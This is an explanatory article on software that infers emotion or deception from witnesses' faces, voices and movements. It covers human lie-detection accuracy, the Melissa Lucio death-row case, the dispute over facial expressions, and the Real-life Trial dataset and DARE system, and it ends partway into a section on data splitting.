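# Automated behavioural analysis of witnesses in court

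## How courts and machines read a witness's behaviour

Automated behavioural analysis of witnesses uses software to infer what a person feels, or whether they are telling the truth, from their face, voice, gaze or movements. The recordings it analyses may come from a courtroom, a police interview or a deposition (sworn questioning before trial, which US lawyers often film). Developers have offered such software to law firms, police forces and border agencies. They usually argue that lying produces patterns of movement too complex for a person to follow.

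Judges and juries already draw inferences from how a witness looks, sounds and moves, as distinct from what the witness says. Lawyers call these inferences *demeanour evidence*. How well people make them sets the standard that software has to beat.

### Why courts want to see the witness

American courts explicitly allow jurors to consider a witness's behaviour as well as their words. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) quotes the model instructions for federal courts in the Eighth Circuit, which direct jurors to a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" and "manner of testifying".

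An appeal court normally has only the transcript, which is the traditional reason appeal judges hesitate to overrule a trial judge on whether to believe a witness. The UK Supreme Court justice Leggatt (2022) collects the classic statements of this rule in *Would you believe it?*. Lord Shaw held in 1919 that a witness's hesitations, or even "the turns of an eyelid", could leave an impression that cannot be reproduced in print. Lord Sumner wrote in 1927 that not having seen the witnesses puts appeal judges in a "permanent position of disadvantage". A Tongan appeal judgment on PacLII still quotes Lord Atkin's 1935 remark about the advantage of "the judge who saw and believed".

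Appeal courts defer less when this reason does not apply. In Northern Ireland, according to a judgment published by Judiciary NI, an appeal court reviews findings more extensively when they rest on documents, which it can read as well as the trial judge could. Appeal courts still defer to findings that rest on a live witness. *Credibility, demeanour, disclosure* (2023) discusses a recent example, *Cox v R*, in which the Privy Council deferred to a trial court in the Turks and Caicos Islands, though other circumstances supported the trial judge's view of the witness. When the pandemic moved hearings online, some English judges objected that they could no longer read faces. Eurozine's *Lying eyes* describes a child-abuse case from that period in which a senior judge overturned a decision to hold the trial remotely.

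A trial judge's impression of a witness is influential and hard to change afterwards. Relying on that impression assumes that seeing the witness helps the judge assess them, a claim psychologists have tested many times.

### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because people generally tend to believe others.

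The judges behind this average were mostly college students, and they were assessing strangers. They had no special training, no instruments and no chance to study a recording repeatedly. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and in 343 of the 384 groups of judges exactly half the statements were lies. A trial judge may watch a witness for hours, hear the cross-examination and compare the answers with the documents. The 54% therefore estimates how accurately people detect lies after briefly watching and listening, not how often courts get witnesses right.

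Leggatt reports that police officers, psychiatrists and judges did no better than lay people at detecting lies, and that longer observation did not raise accuracy. Prior exposure to the speaker helped a little. In the experiments that varied it, Bond and DePaulo found 56% accuracy with exposure and 52% without. They also found that speakers with a strong motive to be believed came across as less honest on silent video. Observers classed 47% of these speakers' statements as truthful, against 54% for speakers without such a motive. Any witness whose credibility is in dispute, honest or not, has a strong motive to be believed.

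The result most relevant to face-reading software is that people detect lies least accurately from silent video. They judged correctly 50.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 53% for sound alone and 54% for sound with picture. In direct comparisons, they also did worse with silent video than with a written transcript. Either the face and body carry very little information about lying, or they carry some that people fail to use. Developers are relying on the second explanation, but human accuracy figures cannot show which is right.

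There is some reason to doubt that demeanour shows whether a witness is honest. The psychologist Tim Levine, whose experiments Leggatt describes, sorted filmed speakers by whether they seemed honest and whether they were. Observers were typically right 70 to 80% of the time when the two matched, but only 30 to 40% of the time when they didn't. Liars with an honest manner fooled the most experienced group of US government agents 85% of the time. A good part of demeanour reflects a person's usual manner, whether or not they are lying.

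In *Watching body language won't catch a liar. Asking these questions will* (Day, 2026), Sharon Leal, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, concludes that interviewers should ignore fidgeting and gaze, and attend to what people say and how they respond to well-chosen questions. Burgoon (2019), in *Separating the Wheat From the Chaff*, is more hopeful about behavioural signs. She accepts that no single sign gives a liar away, but argues that combining signs from face, voice and language, and watching how they change from a person's own baseline, can detect lies better than an unaided juror can. Burgoon declares an affiliation with a company that develops credibility-assessment systems. Her argument is still reasonable, and it is the best case for trying a machine at all, because people have a poor record of detecting lies and software can at least track many signals at once without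 getting tired.

### What a downward glance can show

Suppose a lawyer hands a witness a document and the witness looks down. A product might report this as a drop in gaze, a rise in stress or a sign of deception. These are separate inferences about the witness's movement, emotion and truthfulness, and each needs its own evidence. The witness may look down without feeling stressed, or feel stressed while telling the truth.

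The movement is the easiest to establish, but bad lighting or a badly placed camera can spoil the measurement. Janet Rothwell, who helped build an early British system called Silent Talker, told MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) that the system stopped working altogether when a participant wore glasses. The trial lawyer Marc-Roger Gagné, in Irish Tech News' *Nervous Until Proven Innocent*, mentions having a degenerative eye condition that affects how long Gagné can hold a gaze. A person can explain such a condition in court, but software may simply categorise the behaviour it causes.

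Even if a witness did look down, it may be wrong to infer an emotion, because the witness may have been reading a document. A tightened brow can likewise mean concentration, and psychologists disagree about how far any facial movement reveals a particular feeling.

Even if the witness is anxious, the reason may be that the document is a surprise, that the lawyer is hostile, or that courtrooms make people anxious. Burgoon, who is optimistic about technology, warns that these other causes of anxiety lead observers to mistake truthful witnesses for liars. Leggatt cites a 2003 review of 158 possible cues to deception, in which the correlation between averted gaze and lying was close to zero. A sincere witness can also be mistaken, so even a perfect lie detector would miss false statements that the witness believes.

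Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, told MIT Technology Review that software might outperform people at recognising expressions, but that this would not show whether deception can be inferred from them. Some developers skip the emotion step. Silent Talker learned to classify movements directly as "truthful" or "deceptive", and its co-developer Jim O'Shea said the team had no working model of why the patterns arise and did not need one. This approach avoids one weak inference, but its verdicts depend entirely on the examples the system learned from.

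### From recording to score

Most of these systems follow the same basic steps. A camera or microphone records the witness, and a program turns the recording into *features*, which are measurements such as blink rate, head angle or voice pitch. A *classifier*, a program trained on labelled examples, compares the features with those examples and produces a *score*. If the score is above a set *threshold*, the system flags a lie.

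In *The use of artificial intelligence in interrogation*, Wu, Liu and Huang (2023) describe a lie detector they built for interrogation rooms. They work for the Investigation Bureau of Taiwan's Ministry of Justice. A face-tracking program called OpenFace extracts more than 700 features from the video, 35 of them tied to movements of particular facial muscles. The classifier consists of layers of decision trees, and each tree sorts cases by a series of simple tests. The team trained it on 70% of the samples in a video collection and tested it on the remaining 30%.

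The labels in such a collection, "lie" or "truth", are the *ground truth*, and the classifier has no other information about who was honest. If someone labelled a truthful speaker as a liar, the system learns to associate that speaker's behaviour with lying, and its test score improves when its answer matches the wrong label.

The Taiwanese system reached 95% accuracy on courtroom videos, far above the human average, but the test samples came from the same collection as the training samples. Wu and colleagues say that matching this accuracy in practice would require more footage, including footage of people of Asian descent.

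The final display can look very simple. In the demonstration that MIT Technology Review watched, Silent Talker tracked about 40 "channels" of movement and moved a needle from green toward red as a man gave false answers about a stolen $50.

### Counting the errors

To illustrate the accuracy measures, suppose Bond and DePaulo's human judges hear 100 lies and 100 true statements and perform exactly at their average.

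| | Judged a lie | Judged true | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lies | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| True statements | 39 | 61 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of lies that the judge or system flags, here 47%. *Specificity* is the share of true statements left unflagged, here 61%. Each of the 39 true statements judged to be lies is a *false positive*, the error a witness has most reason to fear. Overall accuracy is 108 correct answers out of 200, or 54%.

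The *base rate* is the share of statements that are lies before anyone applies a test. In the table it is one half, and 47 of the 86 accusations (55%) are correct. If the same judges, with the same sensitivity and specificity, heard 1,000 statements of which only 100 were lies, they would catch 47 lies and wrongly accuse 351 truthful speakers, so about 12% of their accusations would be correct. Nobody knows the base rate of lying on the witness stand, and researchers prefer an even split because it is convenient in the laboratory. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, discusses the implications of using an even split.

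Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The same pattern appears in people's judgements. In Bond and DePaulo's data, groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more true statements, and the groups differed mostly in how suspicious they were. To compare systems without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the *AUC*, the area under a curve, usually the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of true statements wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true statement, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

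Wu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 on the courtroom videos. Bond and DePaulo estimate that human judges see truths as more honest than lies by 0.24 standard deviations. That corresponds to an ROC AUC of roughly 0.57 if the judges' impressions of truths and of lies follow bell curves of equal width. Some researchers instead use a curve that plots precision (the share of flags that are correct) against sensitivity. The area under that curve depends on the base rate, so an AUC means little unless the type of curve is specified.

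### How far use has gone

Lawyers can buy tools of this general kind, although the labels can mislead. Artificial Lawyer's *Emotion Analysis System Can Judge Witness Credibility* (2020) describes CampaignTester, which shows a short video of a witness to 100 or more volunteers and analyses the volunteers' faces second by second. This measures how an audience reacts, not whether the witness is honest. Other vendors do score the witness, and in 2020 the makers of one such tool, Silent Talker, said they were in talks with law firms.

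The record for police mainly covers the development and marketing of these systems. Silent Talker's makers tried to market it to forces around Manchester and Liverpool. The Taiwanese system comes from an investigative agency and its stated purpose is interrogation, but its published results are based on existing video collections, and Wu and colleagues report no trial on real suspects. Research systems are more common, and the same paper compares its results with those of nine earlier methods for judging court videos.

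There is no reliable report of any court, in China or elsewhere, using behavioural analysis to judge the credibility of its own witnesses, though a court could do so without announcing it.

Chinese courts use AI widely. Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China*, an inventory of AI in the country's criminal justice system up to August 2025, lists software for checking evidence, drafting judgments and recommending sentences, but none that assesses witnesses. The closest product appears in *智慧法院解决方案* ("Smart Court Solution"), a sales brochure from the court supplier Tiandy. It offers contactless monitoring of a criminal defendant's breathing and heart rate during the hearing, along with video analysis that detects people leaving early, taking phone calls or breaking the dress code. Tiandy does not claim to detect lies, and the brochure does not name any court that has installed the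 heart-rate monitor. Wu, in a 2024 follow-up from the Taiwanese bureau, warns that heart rate can mislead as a sign of lying because emotion also raises it.

The law dean Liu, in *Practical Application and Prospects of AI Technology*, recommends that Chinese courts adopt "affective computing", software that handles emotion. In 2018, Biometric Update's *Banks in China testing facial micro expression detection for fraud reduction* speculated that the country's internet court might one day use a lender's system for reading micro-expressions, very brief facial movements that some psychologists say betray a concealed emotion. Official policy has since stressed caution. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reported that the president of the Supreme People's Court told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI in trials must keep to an "assistive" role.

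## The Melissa Lucio case and what faces reveal about emotion

In July 2008 a Texas jury convicted Melissa Lucio of murdering her two-year-old daughter, Mariah, and she has been on death row since. The case against her included an officer's account of how she sat during questioning. The officer inferred her guilt from her posture, which is the step that behavioural analysis automates, although nobody used software in her case. Several courts have since considered the value of that testimony.

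### A lowered head in an interrogation room

Paramedics found Mariah unresponsive on the night of 17 February 2007. Lucio said that the girl had fallen down stairs two days earlier. Bruises covered Mariah's body, and police questioned Lucio for about five hours, starting at ten that night. *Melissa Lucio stays on Texas death row* (Brown, 2026) cites a count by the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group, that she asserted her innocence 86 times verbally and 35 times nonverbally. Eventually she told the officers that she had slapped, pinched and bitten Mariah, and that she was responsible. Mariah died of a head injury, but Lucio never admitted striking her head.

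One of the interrogators was Victor Escalon of the Texas Rangers, a state investigative force. He told the jury that Lucio had her head down and was not making eye contact, and said "right there and then, I knew she did something". He testified that people who are hiding the truth slouch and won't look at you, while an honest suspect gets upset, tells the officers to go away and asks for a lawyer. He called the difference "black and white". The trial court later quoted his testimony in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2024).

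Escalon's judgement had the same parts as the software pipeline. He observed some features (head angle, gaze, posture), applied a rule to them and reached a verdict. He had learned the rule from years of interviewing people, whereas software would learn it from labelled recordings. Such experience is an unreliable guide if the officer mostly finds out who was guilty from confessions, because an officer who is sure of someone's guilt will push harder for a confession. Software has the advantage that anyone with enough correctly labelled recordings can run it and count its mistakes, which nobody had ever done for Escalon.

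Escalon, whose authority on body language came from police work, told the jury what Lucio's meant, and the jury heard no opposing expert. *Lucio v. Lumpkin* (2021), a federal appeal decision by the Fifth Circuit, describes two witnesses the defence wanted to call. John Pinkerman, a psychologist, would have explained Lucio's demeanour by her history and psychological makeup, but the trial judge held that such evidence was relevant only to the sentence. Norma Villanueva, a social worker, would have discussed Lucio's body language, but the judge ruled that a social worker was not qualified to do so.

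Villanueva was also offering to judge whether Lucio had been telling the truth, partly from her body language, which complicates any claim of unfairness. This was Escalon's method, used for the defence. The research that Lucio's lawyers later relied on counts against both Escalon and Villanueva.

It is hard to say how much the Ranger's testimony mattered. In 2011 Texas's highest criminal court, the Court of Criminal Appeals, accepted that expert testimony about body language might have countered some of Escalon's remarks. But it held that any error in excluding the experts was harmless, because Lucio had gone on to admit abusing Mariah and had demonstrated the abuse on a doll. The jury had also heard a pathologist rule out a fall. An officer testified that Lucio told her sister on the phone "I did it", but the sister denied this. In 2021 ten of the seventeen judges on the federal appeals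 court let the conviction stand, under a statute that sharply limits when federal judges may overturn a state court's decision.

### What stopped the execution

Texas scheduled Lucio's execution for 27 April 2022, but the Court of Criminal Appeals granted a stay two days before that date. The Associated Press (2022) reported that her supporters by then included lawmakers, celebrities and some of the jurors who had sentenced her.

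The Death Penalty Information Center's *Melissa Lucio* reports that the three-page order sent four claims back to the trial court and refused to consider five others. The four claims were that prosecutors had used false testimony, that new scientific evidence would have prevented a conviction, that Lucio was innocent, and that prosecutors had withheld evidence that would have helped her. The court decided that these claims deserved a hearing on their merits, but it did not find that any of them was true.

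Research on emotion directly supported parts of two claims. In the false testimony claim, Lucio's lawyers challenged both Escalon's reading of her posture and the medical examiner's statement that only abuse could explain the injuries. In the new science claim, they cited the emotion research alongside studies discrediting bite-mark analysis and studies of false confessions. They attached eleven expert statements to the application, including one from Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University who studies how the brain produces emotion, and five from doctors and a forensic dentist.

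Some recent coverage gives the psychology a larger role. *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* ("From the Mona Lisa's Smile to Court Verdicts"; Internetua, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Barrett's latest paper, credits the conclusions of Barrett and colleagues with helping to stop the execution. They helped in the sense that they were among the material the judges had, but the judges would have had the withheld evidence and the medical dispute without them.

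### The trial judge's findings and the 2026 ruling

The claims went back to Arturo Nelson, the judge who had presided over the 2008 trial. The district attorney's office now agreed with the defence that earlier prosecutors had withheld statements by Lucio's other children. A seven-year-old had described Mariah falling down some stairs, and older sisters had described her vomiting, sleeping and struggling to breathe afterwards. Nelson also accepted expert evidence that a clotting disorder, set off by the fall, could have caused the bruises. In October 2024 he found Lucio "actually innocent".

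On demeanour, Nelson found that Escalon's testimony was false and had probably affected the verdict. He relied on Barrett's affidavit, which stated that there is "no single template, fingerprint, or signature" of guilt or innocence that holds for everyone in every situation. Nelson went further and concluded that the jury would not have convicted Lucio if it had heard this research. That is difficult to accept on its own, because the jurors would still have had the pathologist's testimony and Lucio's admissions.

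Nelson also wrote of a scientific "consensus", and dated it to a single 2019 review by Barrett and four other scientists. The defence needed the consensus to be recent, because a Texas prisoner can reopen a case on scientific grounds only if the science was not available at the time of the trial or of an earlier application. "Consensus" is a generous description of the field. The review was also about faces, while Escalon had talked mostly about posture and gaze, although Barrett's affidavit extended the conclusions to the body. The 2003 review of deception cues had already provided more direct evidence about gaze, finding almost no correlation between averted gaze and lying.

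On 24 September 2026 the Court of Criminal Appeals rejected everything Nelson had recommended, by five votes to four. In an unsigned opinion, the majority wrote that the findings "exclusively reflect Applicant's interpretation of the evidence and are often unsupported" (Runnels, 2026, *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down*). Brown reports that the appeal court is the final judge of fact in these cases and the trial judge only recommends. According to Brown, the majority pointed out that Nelson had held no evidentiary hearing in the second round, so nobody had cross-examined the experts. It also did not accept that the children's statements had been withheld or would have mattered, despite the district attorney's concessions.

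The judges' reported disagreements did not concern demeanour. Judge Bert Richardson argued in a 132-page concurrence that a clotting disorder alone could not explain the bruises. Judge David Newell, dissenting, criticised the majority for ignoring the prosecution's concession. The court rejected Nelson's finding about Escalon along with the rest, so no Texas ruling now holds that reading guilt from posture is bad science. But the court did not endorse the Ranger's method by rejecting the whole set of findings. Lucio's lawyers are taking the case to the federal courts, according to ABC News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* (2026). In early October the district attorney said he would seek to carry out the sentence, but there was no execution date.

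### Do faces express emotion the same way everywhere?

Psychologists have argued for decades about the ideas behind Barrett's affidavit. The best-known figure on the other side is Paul Ekman, an American psychologist who visited the Fore people of Papua New Guinea in the 1960s. Few of them had seen Western films or photographs. Ekman told them short stories, such as one about a person whose child had died, and asked them to pick the matching face from a few photographs. They mostly picked the same faces as Americans would, though they mixed up fear and surprise. Ekman concluded that all humans share innate expressions for a handful of basic emotions.

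A person choosing from a few photographs can often work out the expected answer by elimination. The faces were also posed, and real expressions tend to be less clear-cut. KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* reports a study in which researchers made a similar criticism of the stimuli psychologists use. More importantly, an experiment like Ekman's tests which faces people *associate* with anger, whereas finding out what angry people do with their faces requires observing them.

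Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) set out to assemble that second kind of evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They reviewed more than 1,000 papers to see how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, and how often they make that face when they feel something else. They accepted that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than expected by chance. But they found the link too loose, and too dependent on culture, situation and the individual, to infer emotion from a face with confidence. Barrett explains this with her own theory, constructionism. It holds that the brain assembles each instance of anger, and whatever the face does with it, from past experience and the current situation, rather than using a fixed anger circuit that produces a scowl.

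In *Semantic Space Theory* (2021), Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner argue that researchers should measure how many distinct patterns of expression there are, and whether these have sharp boundaries or blend into one another, instead of choosing between six fixed expressions and none. In the largest study in this line of research, published in *Nature* in 2021, Cowen and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise 16 types of facial expression and ran it on 6 million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in particular contexts, and about 70% of that pattern was shared across all 12 world regions they compared.

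This is good evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs. It is much weaker evidence that a face reveals what one person feels, because the videos showed what was going on around people and nobody knew what they felt. The network had also learned its 16 categories from raters who were all English speakers in India, so some of the agreement between regions may come from applying one group's categories to everybody. In a 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and colleagues extend this objection to machine-learning studies from both camps, including their own. According to Internetua, they found that the models mostly reproduced the assumptions and examples that researchers had put in. They propose testing the rival theories on the same varied data, including voice, words and context.

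The forum essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* resolves much of the dispute by pointing out that each side can keep refuting the most extreme version of the other's view. Any correlation above zero between situations and expressions refutes the claim that they are unrelated, and any correlation below one refutes the claim that the link is fixed. The actual correlations lie in between. A court can largely set the theory aside, because it needs to know how strong the link is.

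Escalon said that Lucio was "ashamed", and there is respectable evidence for a shame posture. In 2008 Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto studied judo competitors at the Olympic and Paralympic Games. Losers from most cultures tended to slump their shoulders and narrow their chests, including athletes blind from birth, who could never have copied the posture. So perhaps Escalon read the emotion correctly. But the posture doesn't show why someone is ashamed, which for the athletes was only losing a match. A mother whose child has just died after two days of illness, and who did not take her to a doctor, may feel terrible shame without having hit her.

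### What a scowl says about anger

According to Internetua's summary of the 2026 paper, people in Western studies scowl in about 35% of cases of anger. In the rest, they do something else, such as banging a table.

In the terms used for lie detection, a scowl has a sensitivity of 35% as a test for anger. How likely a scowling person is to be angry also depends on how often people scowl when they are not angry, for example because the sun is in their eyes, and on the base rate of anger.

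Suppose a camera samples 1,000 moments of testimony, and witnesses are angry in 200 of them. If they scowl 35% of the time when angry, they scowl in 70 of those moments. Suppose they also scowl in 10% of the other 800 moments, which adds 80 scowls. Anger then accounts for 70 of the 150 scowls, or 47%. Seeing a scowl should therefore raise an observer's estimate of the chance of anger from 20% to 47%. That makes the scowl real evidence, but the witness is still slightly more likely not to be angry.

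Both the 20% and the 10% are invented for the example. The table keeps the first fixed and varies the second.

| Rate of scowling without anger | Scowls from anger | Scowls without anger | Share of scowls that come from anger |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| 10% | 70 | 80 | 47% |
| 20% | 70 | 160 | 30% |
| 35% | 70 | 280 | 20% |

In the bottom row, people scowl equally often with and without anger, so a scowl is no evidence of anger. Witnesses may well belong towards the lower half of the table, since they spend much of their time reading documents and trying to follow long questions. At the 10% rate, a calm face is less informative than a scowl. Of the 850 moments without a scowl, 130 are angry ones, so seeing no scowl only lowers the chance of anger from 20% to about 15%.

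Better cameras would not change these numbers, because the uncertainty comes from how people behave. In the second row, a program that detected every scowl without error would still be wrong about anger more than half the time.

Combining signals, as Burgoon recommends, could change these figures. At the 10% rate, a scowl is 3.5 times as likely with anger as without it. If a raised voice were equally informative and the two signals were independent, a witness who did both would be angry about 75% of the time. But the signals may not be independent. A witness straining to follow a hostile question through a bad microphone may scowl and speak up for the same reason, without being angry. A developer can find out how much a second signal adds only by testing it on people whose anger is known from another source.

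### Micro-expressions and airport screening

Facial expressions are only loosely linked to emotion, and people can control their faces, but Ekman held that micro-expressions reveal concealed emotions. If so, a fast camera could be better placed than a judge to detect them.

Such movements exist, but they seem to be rare and hard to interpret. In 2008 the psychologists Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke showed people emotional pictures and asked them to respond either with their real feelings or with a false or neutral face. They examined 697 expressions frame by frame. Micro-expressions appeared in 2% of them, and never in both the upper and lower halves of the face at once. Even if all of these had been reliable signs of concealment, a detector that depended on them would have had no evidence to use in the other 98% of expressions.

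The idea had its largest practical trial at American airports. From 2007 the Transportation Security Administration trained officers to identify potential terrorists using 94 criteria, including micro-expressions. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* puts the cost at $900 million by 2013 and reports that the programme led to racial profiling. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the scientific basis in 2013 and recommended limiting the programme's funding. It cited reviews of more than 400 studies, in which people again detected deception at or barely above chance.

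These officers were glancing at a moving queue, so we can't infer from their failure what a camera could do with hours of footage of one witness. But a government agency did buy behavioural screening on a huge scale before anyone had shown that it worked.

### What emotion-recognition accuracy measures

Developers usually test emotion-labelling software by comparing its labels with the ones people gave to the same recordings. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published R1-Omni, a model that uses video and sound together. It matched the human label on 66% of the clips in one collection of mostly film scenes and 58% in another. It matched 43% on recordings of actors from a collection it had not trained on. Newer models probably do better, but film scenes are performances in which actors try to make emotion visible, while many witnesses try to hide it.

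Software can also treat groups differently. In 2018 Lauren Rhue, a researcher in information systems, ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial services, from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when they were smiling as much as white players. Rhue didn't know what any player had felt, so the study measures unequal treatment of similar faces rather than error rates. Both services also predate the current generation of models.

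A gap like that would matter a great deal in court. If software wrongly reports anger in 10% of calm moments for one group and 20% for another, and is otherwise the same, the table above applies to each group separately. An "angry" label would be right 47% of the time for the first group and 30% for the second, but a lawyer would see the same label in both cases.

Even if a model agreed perfectly with human labels, the main problem would remain, because the labels record what onlookers thought they saw. Onlookers don't agree especially well. Two people labelled the same 36,000 images for AffectNet, a widely used collection of face photographs from the internet, and they chose the same category for about 61% of them. Where people do agree, they may be making the same mistake. If a hundred people watched the video of Lucio's interrogation, most of them might well label her "ashamed" or "guilty",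 as Escalon did. A model trained on their labels would score as accurate for agreeing with them.

In 2005 a program assessed the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. Nobody can check whether this was correct, because a painting has no feelings to compare it with. Percentages for a living witness look just as exact, whether or not they are correct.

Some vendors acknowledge the limit. When Amazon updated the emotion labels in Rekognition, its image-analysis service, it warned customers that the software determines only "the physical appearance of a person's face" and not the person's internal emotional state. It pointed out that someone pretending to be sad may not feel sad. Crime Story's *Emotion Recognition in the Criminal Justice System* quotes the warning in an essay by Amanda Knox, whose murder conviction in Italy was later overturned and who has since campaigned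 for Lucio. Strangers have analysed Knox's gestures for signs of guilt since her arrest, but she sees a case for the technology. Knox writes that software might have kept her out of prison if it could compare a suspect with that person's own normal behaviour and recognise their lies with 99% confidence. Such software still would not reveal what a suspect was lying about.

To test for felt emotion, researchers need a label that doesn't come from someone looking at the face. They can ask people what they feel, or put them in a situation that makes most people angry or afraid. Neither method is fully reliable, and a witness with a case to win has reasons to misreport a feeling. Lies are easier to label, because whether a man took $50 from a drawer doesn't depend on how he looked when he denied it. A developer who can establish such facts can label lies directly without identifying emotions first,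 as Silent Talker's makers did.

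## A lie detector trained on courtroom videos

A researcher who stages a theft knows which volunteers are lying, but the volunteers have little to lose. A defendant who fails to convince a jury may go to prison, and that fear might produce behaviour that doesn't occur in a laboratory. A group led from the University of Michigan therefore looked for lies with real consequences. Their paper, *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015), presented 121 short videos, mostly of people testifying in court, each labelled "truthful" or "deceptive". Researchers have trained lie detectors on this Real-life Trial dataset ever since.

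### Where the labels came from

The clips last 28 seconds on average, so the whole collection is under an hour long. Sixty-one are labelled "deceptive" and 60 "truthful". Many come from well-known trials, such as the murder trial of Jodi Arias. Others come from police interrogations and from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners. *SVC 2025* (2025), the report of a research competition that used the clips, also lists crime-related television episodes as a source.

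The researchers could not know directly who was lying, so they relied on what courts and police had concluded. *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*, a 2020 study by an overlapping team (Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues), sets out the labelling rules. The table summarises them and adds, in the last column, how each label could be wrong.

| Speaker | Label | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
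| Convicted defendant, denying the crime | Deceptive | The conviction is mistaken |
| Same suspect, on facts the police had verified | Truthful | The police made a mistake |
| Witness whose account the police had verified | Truthful | The police made a mistake |
| Witness testifying in favour of a guilty suspect | Deceptive | The witness is right, or sincerely mistaken |
| Acquitted defendant | Truthful | The defendant lied, but the prosecution couldn't prove guilt |
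| Exonerated prisoner | Truthful | The statement is false in some other respect |

The first system built on the clips relied on human annotators to note the most frequent behaviour in each clip under nine headings, including eyebrows, gaze and hand movements. When two annotators independently coded the same 56 clips, they agreed on hand movements 95% of the time but on gaze only 55% of the time. A classifier then combined the gestures with the speakers' words. According to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023), it was right 60 to 75% of the time, compared with 62% for people judging the same material.

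The Faculty Lounge's *Lie Detection Software Learns from Real Court Cases* (2015), a post on a law professors' blog, quotes the behaviours the university publicised. Speakers scowled with the whole face in 30% of the deceptive clips and 10% of the truthful ones. The two groups are almost equal in size, so about three-quarters of the scowling speakers were labelled "deceptive", but most speakers with that label did not scowl. Speakers in the deceptive clips also looked straight at the questioner slightly more often (70% against 60%), the opposite of what Victor Escalon told the jury in the Lucio case.

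Some of these patterns reversed in a later analysis. The university reported that liars gestured with both hands more often and used more fillers such as "um". When Şen and colleagues relabelled the same footage by speaker, they found that truthful speakers moved their hands more, and that "um" was the word most strongly associated with truth. With so few people, a handful of talkative or fidgety speakers can create or reverse a pattern.

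Rada Mihalcea, one of the dataset's creators, told Popular Science in *Here's how an AI lie detector can tell when you're fibbing* that the system was unfit for practical use because it was wrong one time in four. She imagined software that would flag something unusual in a statement and leave a person to ask further questions.

### How DARE turns a clip into a score

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Dartmouth College wanted to do without the human annotators, so they built DARE, the Deception Analysis and Reasoning Engine. The World Economic Forum (2018) named the computer scientist Larry Davis as the team's leader. *Deception Detection in Videos* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system works (Zhe Wu of Maryland is not the Wu at the Taiwanese investigation bureau). DARE is now outdated. The team had too little footage to train the neural networks that have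 since taken over video analysis, so it built the system from separate parts, which makes it easier to understand than its successors.

DARE first analyses movement. It compares successive frames to work out how the camera moved, and cancels that motion out. It then scatters points over the picture and follows each for a few frames, which produces many short paths called *trajectories*. The program measures how the motion differs between neighbouring spots around each path. If the whole head drifts, neighbouring spots move together and the measurement stays near zero, but an eyebrow rising on a still forehead produces a larger value. The program does not have to locate the eyes or mouth first, so it can handle a face turned away from the camera.

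A long clip yields more trajectories than a short one, but a classifier needs the same number of inputs every time. DARE therefore converts each clip's measurements into a *Fisher vector*, a list of fixed length. From the training clips it learns K typical clusters of measurements, each with an average and a spread. For a new clip it records how far the measurements lie from each cluster's average and how their spread differs from the cluster's. If each measurement consists of D numbers, the list always has 2 × D × K numbers. It does not keep the order of events, so DARE cannot tell whether a witness flinched before or after a difficult question, which would matter in cross-examination.

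The next part consists of five detectors, for frowning, raised eyebrows, upturned lip corners, protruding lips and a head turned to the side. The team cut the videos into four-second pieces, labelled each piece for the five behaviours, and trained the detectors on the motion measurements. DARE averages each detector's output over the whole clip. The paper calls the behaviours micro-expressions, but it uses the term very loosely. Micro-expressions are very brief facial movements, which a head turn is not, and the Michigan annotators, whose coding singled out these five behaviours, had recorded whichever behaviour was most frequent in a clip.

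DARE cuts the audio into short slices and measures the strength of different frequencies in each, on a scale that roughly follows human hearing. This captures the sound of a voice and ignores the words, but it can also pick up the room and the microphone. DARE replaces each word in the transcript with 300 numbers that reflect which other words tend to occur near it. It then applies the same Fisher encoding to the sound and the words as it does to the motion.

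Four classifiers each score the clip, and DARE takes a weighted average of their scores:

S = α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + α₃S₃ + α₄S₄

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the scores for motion, sound and transcript, and S₄ is the score from the expression detectors. The four weights α are all positive and add up to 1. In an invented example where scores run from 0 to 1, a clip gets 0.7 for motion, 0.8 for sound, 0.4 for transcript and 0.6 for expressions. With weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, the final score is 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.67. Someone who sees only the 0.67 can't tell that sound contributed most to it.

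### Keeping the same person out of training and testing

The team discarded 17 clips with major scene changes or editing, leaving 54 deceptive and 50 truthful ones. DARE's results therefore come from the cleaner clips.

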